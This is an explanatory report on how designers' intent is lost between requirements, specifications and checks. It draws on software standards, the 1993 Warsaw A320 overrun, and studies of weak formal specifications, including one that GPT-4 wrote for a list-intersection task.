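# Verification and validation: how designers' intent enters engineering and AI training

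## What verification and validation mean

Verification checks a product against its specification, the written description of how it should behave. Validation checks the product, or the specification itself, against what people want. Engineers distinguish the two because a product can match its specification exactly and still not be what people want. The distinction developed in software and aerospace work. It is now relevant to AI too, because developers train models against automatic checks that stand in for a person's judgement.

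In *Software Engineering*, a survey of the field, Boehm (1979) describes an order-processing project that ran into this trouble. The programmers worked from the top down, deriving each part of the program from the part above it, and did what Boehm calls "a beautiful job". But the project had not spent enough effort on deciding what belonged at the top. The finished system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced. Further tests of the code against its own design would probably have found little wrong.

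In *What can we expect from program verification?*, Jackson (2006) gives a smaller example, from geometry. A programmer can prove that a program correctly computes the convex hull of a set of points, the tightest convex shape around them. The proof doesn't help a user who needed the smallest cube containing the points.

### The basic terms

Intent is what the people a system serves want it to do, or what its designers want on their behalf, including things nobody wrote down. Those people may disagree. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), an international standard that engineers usually call 15288, counts anyone with a right, share, claim or interest in a system as a stakeholder. Its examples include buyers, users, regulators and people whom the system merely affects. A note adds that some stakeholders' interests can oppose each other or the system. Anyone who validates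 a product therefore has to decide whose intent counts, and the usual definitions don't specify this.

A requirement states an effect that the system must bring about in the world. A specification describes the system's own behaviour precisely enough to check a product against it. In Jackson's example of a road junction, the requirement is orderly and safe traffic, and the specification is the rules for switching the lights. Many engineers use "requirement" for both. The 15288 definition allows this because it covers any statement that "translates or expresses a need" with its constraints and conditions, so "specified requirements" often means the specification.

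An oracle is whatever decides whether a behaviour passes, whether that is a test, a proof checker, a learned model or a person. It can be wrong by accepting behaviour that people would reject (a false pass) or by rejecting behaviour that they would accept (a false fail).

An example from Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, shows how these terms fit together. Boehm takes the untestable requirement "real-time response to status queries" and rewrites it with limits of 2 seconds, 10 seconds and 2 minutes for three types of query. A stopwatch can now serve as the oracle, but it cannot show whether 2 seconds is fast enough for the operator. If 2 seconds is too slow, the stopwatch will keep giving false passes. Boehm is still right to insist on the rewritten version, because without a requirements specification there is nothing to test against.

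### Boehm's two questions

*Software Verification and Validation* (Wallace and Fujii, 1989), a guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces organised checking of this kind to the loss of a spacecraft. A programmer had misused a hyphen, so the guidance software of an Atlas rocket computed its steering commands from incorrect radar data, and the error destroyed the Mariner probe on board. (Wallace and Fujii date the accident to 1961; NASA lost Mariner 1 in July 1962.) The US Air Force then demanded an independent review of the guidance equations and software for every later mission-critical space launch. In the terms above, this was a failure of verification, because everyone agreed on what the guidance was for and the program did not do it.

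Most engineers remember the difference by two questions from Boehm: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. The questions come from work he presented at a conference as *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979) and returned to in a journal article, *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984).

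The formal definitions that go with the questions are narrower. Lecture slides from UC Irvine reproduce them from the 1984 article. Verification determines whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation evaluates the software at the end of development for compliance with the software requirements. Both definitions involve checking a product against a document, so a team whose requirements were wrong from the start could satisfy both and still build the wrong product. A 1993 National Academies report on Space Shuttle software is closer to the questions. It derives verification from the Latin *veritas*, truth, and ties it to what the engineers specified. It derives validation from *valere*, to be worth, and ties it to the system's operational goals.

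### Dijkstra's two concerns

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra drew the same distinction for a different purpose. He wanted programmers to prove their programs correct by formal reasoning, and he needed to separate out the questions that such reasoning cannot answer. Dijkstra, Parnas and colleagues (1989) debated the matter in *Teaching Computing Science*. Dijkstra described a specification as a "logical firewall" between two concerns. The "pleasantness problem" is whether people would like to have an engine that meets the specification, and the "correctness problem" is how to design one that does. He thought the first called for psychology and experimentation and the second for the manipulation of symbols. Jackson describes the correctness concern as checking whether the program satisfies its formal specification. He equates correctness with building the program right and pleasantness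 with building the right program.

Two of Dijkstra's opponents in the debate asked where the specification would come from. Terry Winograd, known for early work in AI, objected that a proof of correctness presupposes that somebody else has done the hard part, creating a formal specification appropriate to the task. Richard Karp, a specialist in algorithms, doubted that anyone could write the specification first. He quoted his colleague John Ousterhout, whose team had spent years fixing bugs in a large system called Sprite. Ousterhout wrote that many of the subtlest bugs arose because the team's view of how the system should behave had turned out to be wrong. Dijkstra granted in reply that the choice of a specification "may be far from obvious", but held that the firewall was worth the effort wherever people managed to build one.

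The critics dispute when verification and validation should happen, not whether they differ. Ousterhout's bugs are failures of validation that came to light during programming, and describing them that way requires both concepts. On timing, the evidence favours the critics. Boehm's 1979 survey cites IBM's Santa Teresa software organisation, where the average project's requirements changed by 25% during development, even though IBM set them itself. A specification that changes this much still separates two kinds of question, but it cannot separate two periods of a project. Boehm also writes that an engineer who turns an arbitrary specification into a correct program has not met the full responsibility of the job.

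### What the standards compare a product with

The 15288 standard lists verification, transition and validation as separate processes, in that order. Transition moves a system into the setting where people will operate it. The order makes sense because engineers can verify a system on a test bench, but validating it requires the conditions of use or a good imitation of them.

SEBoK, the online body of knowledge for systems engineers, collects the standards' definitions. Its *Verification (glossary)* gives the wording of the 2015 edition of 15288, which the 2023 edition replaced. It defines verification as a set of activities that compares a system or system element "against the required characteristics", including specified requirements and the design description. *Validation (glossary)* draws on the same edition and defines validation as activities meant to give confidence that the system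 can accomplish "its intended use, goals and objectives" in the intended operational environment. Each entry ends by turning one of Boehm's questions into a statement, that the system was built right for verification and that the right system was built for validation.

IEEE 1012, the standard for verification and validation, dates from 1986. It defines verification as checking whether the products of a development phase satisfy the conditions set at the start of that phase. Under its definition of validation, which SEBoK reproduces, the software must satisfy the system requirements allocated to it, "solve the right problem", and satisfy intended use and user needs.

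In both standards, engineers verify against something they already have in writing. They validate against intended use and user needs, which lie outside any document, but the 15288 wording explains these in parentheses as "meet stakeholder requirements", and the IEEE 1012 definition begins with allocated requirements. A team in a hurry can read either definition as permission to validate against a second document that the stakeholders wrote or signed. That is better than no check, but it leaves in place every mistake and omission the stakeholders made in that document.

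### The V-model

Engineers often draw the relation between descriptions and checks as a letter V. The left arm shows how they break stakeholders' needs into smaller and more exact descriptions. They start with an operational concept, which sets out how people will use the system, then write requirements for the whole system, specifications for its larger parts, and finally specifications for single components. Designers and programmers make the components at the bottom of the V. The right arm shows how the team assembles components into larger parts and those parts into the delivered system. At each level, the team checks what it has assembled against the description at the same height on the left.

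For an order-processing system, testers would first check the data-entry module against its specification, then check the assembled program against the system requirements. At the top of the right arm, clerks would put real orders through the program. If nobody had asked what clerks do when a customer changes an order by telephone, every specification down the left arm would omit that case, and the program would pass every check until the clerks used it.

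Some versions of the V therefore put checks on the left arm too. Armstrong's *Validation* (2011), a talk to INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, reproduces one by Dennis Buede, who wrote a textbook on system design. Buede's version includes three checks that a team can make before anything is built: conceptual validity, requirements validity and design validity. Verification compares delivered parts with their specifications. Operational validity and acceptability concern the delivered system, the people who will use it and the work they will do with it. The V shows which product should match which description, and it need not set the order of the work. The 15288 standard prescribes no life-cycle model and allows teams to repeat its processes and run them concurrently.

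### Conflicting uses of the words

Slides from a course at Harvey Mudd College warn students that the terminology "is not standardized" and that some people say "verification" when they mean validation or testing. Much of the confusion arises because people don't say what they have verified or validated. In 2017, Ryan and Wheatcraft proposed always naming the object alongside the word. INCOSE's *Verification and Validation in Context*, a diagram derived from their paper, lists a pair of questions for each stage of the work.

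| Object of the check | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Are the needs defined correctly? | Are we building the right thing? |
| Requirements | Are the requirements defined correctly? | Are we building the right thing? |
| Design | Did we design it right? | Do we have the right design? |
| Finished system | Did we build it right? | Did we build the right thing? |
| System in operation | Is the system still right? | Do we still have the right system? |

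Two of these validations matter most for the rest of this report. Requirements validation checks the written requirements against intent, usually before building begins. System validation checks the finished system with its users, in the conditions where they use it.

People most easily confuse verification with validation when they are checking requirements. Requirements verification checks a requirement's quality, meaning whether it is concise, consistent with the rest, traceable and testable. Requirements validation checks whether it is the right requirement. Armstrong describes a discussion that was meant to validate a maximum delivery time for messages. The participants noticed a possible conflict with the data reliability requirement, which let the system lose a percentage of its data, because a lost message never arrives. Nobody considered whether the specified time made any difference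 to operations.

Industries define the two terms differently. In civil aviation, SAE's ARP4754B, the guideline for developing aircraft and their systems, uses "validation" only for showing that requirements are correct and complete; checks on the implemented system count as verification. Armstrong notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2006 systems engineering manual restricts "validation" in the same way. Other definitions include more activities, which the manual covers elsewhere under other names. NASA also applies "validation" to documents before building begins, to ensure that they define the right behaviours. By contrast, an older American military usage reserves "verification" for single steps of development and "validation" for the finished software, with both checked against written requirements. Even Boehm uses "validation" loosely. His 1983 principle "perform continuous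 validation" is advice to remove errors of every kind early, and much of that work is verification according to the questions he himself uses to distinguish the two terms.

Armstrong thinks blurring verification and validation does harm. When he asked his students to name validation risks and early remedies, they mostly named risks of missing a technical specification, and their remedies were mostly more verification, such as extra testing. Few proposed visiting the site or having a user try a prototype. Some firms told appraisers that validation was the customer's responsibility. He gives no counts, so this is a teacher's impression, but it is what one would expect where "validation" has come to mean a last round of tests.

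Modellers and machine-learning developers use "validation" in other senses. Validating a simulation means confirming that it correctly reflects the situation it is supposed to model, which need not involve anybody's wishes. In machine learning, a validation set is data that developers hold back from training and use to compare versions of a model and choose its settings. A good score on it means that the model predicts the held-back labels well, but those labels may not record what anyone wants. For example, a model that predicts which orders a company's clerks turned down last year can score well on its validation set even if the company bought the model because the clerks were turning down the wrong orders.

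## Turning what people want into a specification

Before anyone can check a product against a specification, somebody has to write one based on what people want. Intent can get lost at this step, because people want effects in the world, while a specification covers only what a machine senses and does.

*Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, is an influential account of turning what people want into a specification. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out, writing down and revising what a system should achieve. Zave recalls that the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some basic issues better. In her summary of the paper, the environment (the part of the world the project is about) is "the only thing" for requirements.

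### Requirements, assumptions and the machine

Besides requirements (R) and specifications (S), the account uses assumptions about the world (W), which describe the environment as it is without the machine or in spite of it. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course handout based on the 1997 paper, distinguishes them by grammatical mood. W is in the indicative, which states facts, while R and S are in the optative, which expresses wishes.

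In their 1995 paper *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave call a specification a restricted kind of requirement. It may mention only the parts of the environment that the machine shares, such as a button or a sensor reading, and it may constrain only those that the machine controls. Most of what people care about is outside these shared parts, such as safe traffic in Jackson's road-junction example.

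W has to bridge that gap. The designers' task is to find an S for which

W, S ⊨ R

which means that R holds in every situation where W and S both hold. The statements must also be consistent with each other, because contradictory statements imply anything at all. Designers choose S, but they don't get to choose whether W is true. If W is false, the formula guarantees nothing, and a machine can meet S perfectly while R fails.

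*From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's review of Jackson's work, illustrates this with a car maker that wants a handbrake to release itself when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot sense what the driver wants, but it can read a variable that records whether the engine is speeding up and set a variable that controls the brake. The specification S therefore requires the controller to set the brake variable to "off" whenever the engine variable reads "up".

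Getting from S to R takes four assumptions:

- The engine variable reads "up" exactly when the engine is speeding up.
- The brake variable is "off" exactly when the handbrake is physically released.
- The engine speeds up exactly when someone presses the accelerator.
- The driver presses the accelerator exactly when he or she wants to start.

If all four hold, R follows by substituting one phrase for another. But the third assumption is false, because an engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts. On a hot day the controller can release the handbrake when the driver wants to stay put, even though it fully satisfies S.

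Van Lamsweerde points out that designers can negotiate, weaken or replace a requirement, but not a fact. In the handbrake case, they could make the controller ignore a rise in engine speed caused by the air conditioning, or give the driver a release button. He also distinguishes several kinds of statement within W, including laws of nature, hypotheses that usually hold (for example, that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°), and what he calls expectations, which are about what people will do, such as pressing the pedal when they want to start. Software cannot enforce an expectation, so making it true may take written procedures or training.

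### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in a storm, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the six crew and one of the 64 passengers died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the signals the aircraft's systems used as evidence that it was on the ground.

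An A320 uses ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes to slow down after landing. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Ground spoilers and reverse thrust would be dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's logic kept both locked until certain conditions held, and the crew could not override the lock.

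| Device | Condition for it to work | When it worked, counted from the first contact with the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears (at least 6,300 kg on each), or wheel speed above 72 knots on both | Fully extended after 11 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears | Started to move after 12 seconds, full effect after 14 |
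| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main landing gears turning above a threshold speed | After about 13 seconds |

The official report gives two conflicting thresholds for the wheel brakes. In its description of the system, the threshold is 80% of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer, but in its account of the landing, it is 72 knots. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, also states the second condition differently, saying that one main wheel on the ground and turning at 72 knots was enough to release both the spoilers and the reversers. None of these versions changes the outcome, because neither kind of evidence arrived in time.

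Earlier flights had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind that can take lift away from an aircraft close to the ground. Ladkin explains in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* that pilots who expect windshear often fly the approach faster to keep some speed in reserve. The crew added about 20 knots, the most that Lufthansa's manual allowed. The control tower had reported a wind that amounted to a light headwind, but a weather front was crossing the airport, and the flight recorder shows a tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown, above the limit of 10. At 50 feet, the aircraft's airspeed was 159 knots, compared with the 130 recommended for its weight, and its ground speed was 172 knots.

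At that airspeed the wings still carried most of the aircraft's weight. Leyman estimates that they held up 49.5 of its roughly 59 tonnes when the nose wheel touched at 149 knots. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 needed to compress both main shock absorbers. The pilot was also banking right against a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first, 770 metres along the runway. The recorder registered the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

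Heavy rain had covered the runway with water up to several millimetres deep, and three of the four main tyres were badly worn. According to Leyman, the tyres on the ground aquaplaned, sliding on the water without gripping, so the wheels never spun fast enough to meet the wheel-speed condition. By the time the left shock absorber compressed, the aircraft had 1,275 metres of runway left, and it ran off the end at 72 knots.

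### Which statement was false

In Zave and Jackson's terms, R was that the spoilers and reversers should work as soon as the aircraft is on the runway and never while it is flying. S was the set of conditions in the table. The Main Commission found the aircraft serviceable, and by its account the devices responded once their conditions held, so S was met. W included two assumptions. Nothing at Warsaw contradicted the first, that an aircraft in flight never produces the signals the logic requires. The second, that an aircraft on the runway produces them promptly, was false at Warsaw, where the aircraft was on the runway for nine seconds without producing them.

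Van Lamsweerde suggests that the accident may have come from one wrong assumption about the world, that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. Aquaplaning made that assumption false, but it explains only part of the delay. According to the official account, the reversers did not depend on wheel speed. They stayed locked because the designers had also assumed that an aircraft on the runway rests its weight on both main landing gears. That assumption failed mainly because of the high airspeed and the bank.

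Leyman's model of the landing gives an estimate of how much the delay mattered. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a guide to the literature on the crash, identifies him as the former head of A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace. He guessed some of the aerodynamic values from experience. In his model, the aircraft stops 3,160 metres from the start of a runway that he takes to be 2,830 metres long. If the only change is that one main wheel and the nose wheel are enough to release the devices, as on the Airbus A330 and A340, the distance falls to 2,745 metres. (His discussion gives 2,510 metres, but in his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning.) A margin of 85 metres is thin for a model with guessed inputs, so different logic might have prevented the accident, but this is not certain.

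Keeping airspeed and tailwind within Lufthansa's limits would have made a larger difference, reducing the distance to 2,225 metres by Leyman's calculation. He concludes that the crew's decisions, the design and the conditions were all causes, and that it is not useful to single one out. The official report puts the crew's decisions first and says that design features limited the braking available to them. Warsaw is therefore weak evidence that a bad specification can crash an aircraft by itself, but it is good evidence that a system can meet its specification while failing the people on board.

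Leyman also calculated that the logic works up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual let pilots add 15 knots, which left a margin of 8. Lufthansa's manual let them add 20, which left 3, in winds that might reach 30. Whether W was true therefore depended partly on a number in an airline's manual, and checking the software against its specification would not have involved that manual.

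The repairs addressed different parts of the formula. Leyman understood from informal contacts that Lufthansa temporarily advised pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather. Flaps extend the wing for landing, and full flap adds a great deal of lift near the ground, so this advice made W true more often without changing S. He also understood that Airbus changed S by adding logic that removes some of the lift immediately on touchdown.

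### How many errors begin in the requirements

In *Software Requirements* (1976), Bell and Thayer, two engineers at the American defence contractor TRW, asked whether requirements arise naturally from an obvious need. They analysed data on two very different types of software requirements and found that problems in the requirements were important and surprisingly similar across the two projects.

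*The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, a set of University of Waterloo course slides, attributes 50–60% of software defects to the requirements phase, 15–30% to design and 10–20% to implementation. The slides conclude that developers are fairly good at implementing what they think they want but bad at knowing what they want. The ranges include both dangerous and trivial defects, and they depend on how people assign each defect to a phase. Someone compiling such figures could classify the Warsaw logic as a requirements defect or a design defect, and might leave it out because the official report put the crew's decisions first.

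The slides distinguish two ways in which requirements lead to wrong behaviour. Either their writers misunderstand a situation and specify the wrong behaviour for it, or they leave the situation out and the system does something nobody planned. The Warsaw logic is an example of the first, since it explicitly kept the reversers locked when one shock absorber was uncompressed. An engineer reading the specification could have seen that rule, but would have had to think about a fast landing in a crosswind to see that it was wrong. Engineers have techniques for prompting such thoughts before they build anything.

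### Whose intent counts

The formula W, S ⊨ R takes R as given and does not specify who supplies it. The Waterloo handout says that a requirement expresses the customer's desires. An airliner's customer is an airline, but the passengers and crew have the most at stake in its brakes.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk on accidental nuclear war to a physicians' congress, imagines a longer chain. The people want peace. The President thinks this means a strong defence, and the Defense Department thinks a strong defence means nuclear weapons systems. The weapons designers ask for control systems to monitor radar signals, and computer companies have to respond to six kinds of radar pattern. Engineers build amplifiers with certain characteristics. Finally, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a particular wire. If a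 correct program is one that does what was intended, Smith asks, "whose intent matters?" He suggests it could be the technician's, or it could be what people with twenty years of hindsight would say should have been intended.

The W, S, R account helps explain why the question is hard. Van Lamsweerde describes how engineers link several such arguments: a specification implies a requirement, which implies a higher requirement, and so on. Smith's chain has that form, and every link needs its own assumption. An engineer can test whether four volts on the wire corresponds to a certain radar pattern. Another assumption in the chain is that nuclear weapons bring peace, but engineers have no special authority on that, and the technician may never hear of it. The technician can still do the job properly, provided nobody takes a correct program as evidence that the links above it hold.

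Smith's people might all share one aim and still lose it when they translate it into a specification. Stakeholders can also want different things from the start, in which case they usually negotiate. Sawyer recommends settling trade-offs before committing further resources to a project. He also advises writing user requirements in structured natural language about the stakeholders' own business, so that they can judge the requirements themselves. These practices protect only people who take part or have someone to speak for them. If the negotiators drop a requirement to end a conflict, no later check against the requirements document will reveal that it is missing.

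Designers can also keep both requirements and rank them. In Jackson's example of a hotel lift, guests want service and everyone wants safety. When a fault occurs, the service requirement may call for the motor to run while the safety requirement calls for it to stop. Jackson treats the two as separate problems, each with its own software, and gives safety precedence when they conflict. Because the ranking is explicit, people who disagree with it can challenge it.

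The Warsaw lock resolved a conflict of this kind. The pilots tried to brake straight after the first contact, and the aircraft's logic prevented it. The lock protected everyone on board against a crew that might deploy the spoilers and reversers in the air by mistake, but it also overruled a crew that was right to want them on the ground. The Main Commission asked Airbus to look into letting crews use them in an emergency even when the logic's criteria were not met. Allowing such an override and forbidding it both carry risks, and verification cannot determine which people would prefer.

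### Why a formalised requirement stays incomplete

Better negotiation and more careful writing would reduce these losses, but Jackson argues that they cannot remove them, because a requirement formalised in exact logical or mathematical terms "is always incomplete". People can easily ask for a convenient telephone service, but they may be unable to say in detail what would make it convenient. They find out by trying one version after another. At any time, the requirement consists of some properties of the current version that people approve of and some that they have come to reject, so a specification derived from it is just as provisional. Car makers have been working out what people want from a car in this way for more than 120 years.

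Jackson gives four further reasons why formal descriptions of the world are imperfect, and the Warsaw landing illustrates each of them.

The terms in such a description are fuzzy, even those that look exact. At Warsaw, an aircraft with one main wheel on the runway and its wings still supporting most of its weight was a borderline case of "on the ground".

Designers also have to approximate continuous quantities with fixed cut-offs. A landing happens gradually, but the logic counted the aircraft as landed only once the load on the shock absorber on each side reached 6,300 kg.

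There is no limit to what might make a statement about the world true or false. In one case, worn tyres affected whether an aircraft's wheels turned on the runway. Smith describes a more alarming case from October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way. The radar was detecting its own signals reflected from the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Officials assessing the threat dismissed it, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

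Finally, effects that designers can safely ignore one at a time may matter together. Jackson imagines a machine tool with two motors, where the power supply can handle either motor starting alone but is overloaded if both start at the same time. At Warsaw the extra airspeed, the tailwind, the bank and the water on the runway all contributed to the accident. By Leyman's figures, the aircraft would have stopped in time if there had been no aquaplaning, or if there had been neither excess speed nor a tailwind.

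Meyer (2019), in *Are my requirements complete?*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking "complete with respect to what?" Showing that a specification is complete would require a fuller description of everything the stakeholders want and everything the environment imposes, and that description could itself be incomplete. Meyer accepts that nobody can be sure a specification leaves nothing out, but he adds that engineers can assess narrower kinds of completeness, such as whether it gives a response to every combination of inputs. The A320's rules for the spoilers and reversers, as the official report states them, would pass that check, because every combination of shock-absorber and wheel-speed signals either releases a device or keeps it locked.

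## Validating requirements before anything is built

A team can check its requirements for mistakes and gaps before it builds anything, though nobody can prove that a set of requirements is complete. ARP4754B's two tests, correctness and completeness, call for different methods because a reader can spot an incorrect requirement on the page, while a missing one isn't there to read.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering, lists qualities that each requirement should have, such as being necessary, unambiguous and verifiable. A careful editor can check a requirement's wording, but can't tell whether the requirement is necessary without finding out who needs it.

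### From the written need to the world

*Gathering Requirements*, a 2023 set of CMU lecture slides on systems that include machine learning, uses a lane-keeping assistant for cars as an example. The requirement is that the car not veer out of its lane. Developers can check this requirement, and the more detailed ones they derive from it, long before they have an assistant to test.

Engineers begin by tracing each requirement to the need it serves. In INCOSE's diagram, stakeholders' real-world expectations lead to an integrated set of needs, which leads to requirements. The engineers who wrote the requirements usually judge the trace themselves. It exposes needs that the requirements miss, as well as unneeded requirements, such as one for a feature somebody added because the camera made it easy. But the trace only covers needs that were written down. If nobody recorded that drivers sometimes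 cross a line on purpose to give a cyclist room, every requirement can have a perfect trace and the finished lane-keeping assistant will still steer against the driver.

The next step is to ask stakeholders to check the requirements for misunderstandings and gaps. CMU recommends combining this with an inspection by engineers, similar to a code review, and a checklist of important qualities. A driver reading the requirements may well bring up the cyclist, but reviewers mostly know their own circumstances. The slides quote a 2022 Slate article about IBM's Watson, which recommended medical treatments that were unavailable where the patients lived or that conflicted with the local institution's protocols. Doctors at that institution could have pointed out both problems, but doctors elsewhere probably could not. Teams sometimes invent personas, fictional users who represent people they did not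 interview, but these reflect only what the team thought to include.

Walking through scenarios helps find missing requirements. Engineers and experienced users take a situation, such as roadworks with two sets of lane markings, and work out step by step what the car would do if it followed the requirements. If the requirements don't cover the situation, or would lead to alarming behaviour, the group has found a fault. A scenario with a fast landing in a crosswind might have exposed the rule that delayed braking at Warsaw. The method can miss a fault if nobody thinks of the relevant scenario, as happened with the rising moon at Thule.

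Some faults appear only when people have something to try. Customers often don't know what they want until they see it, as CMU notes, so developers show them a prototype or an executable specification, which a computer can run. If the product will use machine learning, developers can run a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a person stands in for the model, for example by writing a chatbot's replies. Users can then react to things that no document mentioned. But their approval of a person's replies doesn't show whether they would tolerate the mistakes of the model that later replaces that person.

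Finally, the team records its assumptions about the world, the W in Zave and Jackson's formula, and tests them. The lane-keeping assistant works only if its sensors report the lane accurately and the driver responds to warnings. Engineers can measure how well a camera reads wet road markings and how quickly drivers react, so testing these assumptions relies less on stakeholders' opinions. CMU warns against assuming that a learned model never raises a false alarm or that its training data are representative. People can also deliberately make an assumption false. In one case on the slides, police reportedly found a Tesla containing a weight of the kind drivers use to make the car register hands on the steering wheel. Tests before construction will miss assumptions that nobody wrote down or that later become false, so CMU advises monitoring assumptions after release.

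### What automatic checks compare

When engineers write requirements in a formal language, software can do some of the checking. A consistency check searches for situations in which two requirements cannot both be met. Suppose a door must unlock whenever the fire alarm sounds, but must stay locked at night. These requirements conflict if the alarm sounds at night. The check can find the conflict, but people have to decide which requirement should take priority.

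A weaker check might test only whether both requirements can hold together, which they can on any night without a fire. Engineers call a property vacuous when it holds only because the situation it covers never arises. A typical example is a rule that every request must receive an acknowledgement, checked on a design in which no request can occur. The design satisfies the rule, but this doesn't show whether it would acknowledge a request.

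To detect vacuity, a tool replaces part of the property and repeats the check. If the property still holds whatever replaces "acknowledgement", that part did not affect the result. According to *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), Beer and colleagues at IBM found that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously the first time engineers ran formal verification on a hardware design. They also reported that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. These findings come from one company's hardware work, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

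Engineers can also keep the property fixed and change the system, which is called mutation. Each altered version is a mutant. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) gives the usual definition of mutation coverage, in which a property covers an element of the system if changing that element makes the property false. An uncovered element may be one that the specification fails to address, but not always. If any one of several requests is enough to make the property true, changing them one at a time never makes it false, so they all count as uncovered even though each helps make the property true.

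In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied mutation to Dafny, a programming language in which programs include their specifications and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. Their tool makes a small change to the code, such as swapping one comparison for another or deleting a block, and runs the verifier again. If the changed program, called a mutant, still passes, the specification may be too weak to distinguish a right program from a wrong one. A mutant can also pass because the change doesn't affect what the program does, so someone has to check each surviving mutant. The researchers used 794 real programs, examined 284 surviving mutants by hand, and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

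Few practitioners seem to rely on such tools alone. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites interviews with 30 people about property-based testing, in which a computer generates many inputs and checks a general property on each. Seven said they used mutation testing to check whether a property was real, and eight said they looked at examples.

All these checks compare one written artefact with another.

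| Check | What it compares | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Requirements with each other | No system can meet them all in every situation |
| Vacuity | Altered versions of a property with a model of the system | The property holds for an empty reason |
| Mutation of the system | A property with altered versions of the system | The specification is too weak |
| Mutation of test answers | A specification with altered outputs | The specification is too weak |

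The checks take little effort because they can reveal mistakes without anyone consulting a stakeholder. For the same reason, requirements can pass all of them and still describe a product that nobody wants.

### A specification that an empty list satisfies

Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses a small example to show how a weak specification can get past careful readers. In Lahiri (2026), *Intent Formalization*, the task is to find the elements that two lists have in common. OpenAI's GPT-4 model wrote a specification in Dafny with two clauses:

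- If an element is in the result, it is in both lists.
- No element appears in the result twice.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". But an empty list satisfies it for any input, because it contains no element that could break either clause. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore pass verification. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first clause fixes the specification by requiring every shared element to appear in the result.

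Lahiri proposes two measures that would catch such a fault before anyone writes the program. Both use a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected output. A specification is sound with respect to the tests if it accepts every expected output. To measure completeness, a tool replaces the expected outputs with altered ones and counts how many the specification rejects:

completeness = altered outputs rejected ÷ all altered outputs

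In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) works through one test of the common-elements specification, with inputs [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] and expected output [4, 5]. The specification accepts [4, 5], so it is sound on this test. It rejects the altered output [6], because 6 is not in the second list, but it accepts [4] and [5], each of which leaves out a shared element. Its completeness score is 0.6, equivalent to rejecting three of five altered outputs. A specification that accepted every output would be sound but score zero for completeness.

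The tool could process 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. On most of those, its scores matched the reviewers' labels. Besides the common-elements case, it found two weak specifications that the reviewers had labeled "strong". One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but the specification accepted any answer at least that large, so a program could return a million every time.

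The tool also reported three "strong" specifications as unsound because of errors in the tests. For example, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. (The 2026 article describes such cases as inconsistent specifications and counts two.) The tool had correctly detected that a specification and a test disagreed, but a person who knew the correct result had to decide which was wrong.

The completeness score also depends on how the tool alters outputs. For lists, Lahiri's version drops an element or inserts a random one, which may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. An altered output can also be acceptable. In the common-elements task, [5, 4] is as good an answer as [4, 5], so a specification can rightly accept both. Lahiri therefore treats completeness as a fraction and does not require every specification to reach 1.

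### Whether only the user can judge

Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct. The repaired common-elements specification supports this. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], it requires [2], but someone comparing two lists of payments might want [2, 2], because two payments of the same amount are still two payments. The words "common elements" fit both readings, so the user has to say which one they meant. Soundness and completeness will not reveal the difference unless a test contains a repeated element, in which case its expected output shows which reading the test's writer chose.

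The claim is weaker when people have to judge what a specification would bring about. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people formal rules for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for how quantities may change over time. Participants had to judge whether the rules would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to judge specifications valid, which made them more accurate on valid specifications than on invalid ones. Familiarity with formal methods and level of education both significantly affected accuracy.

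In that experiment, the researchers defined harm and the task. Whether the rules achieved the intended result was then a matter of fact that did not depend on the players' wishes, and an analysis of the game answers such questions more reliably than a person reading formulas. Airline passengers can say that they want the brakes to work on landing, but they have no special knowledge of whether wheels spin up on a wet runway. So the user decides what the effect should be, while engineers and measurements are better at showing whether a specification will produce it. A product that affects many people also has no single user to ask.

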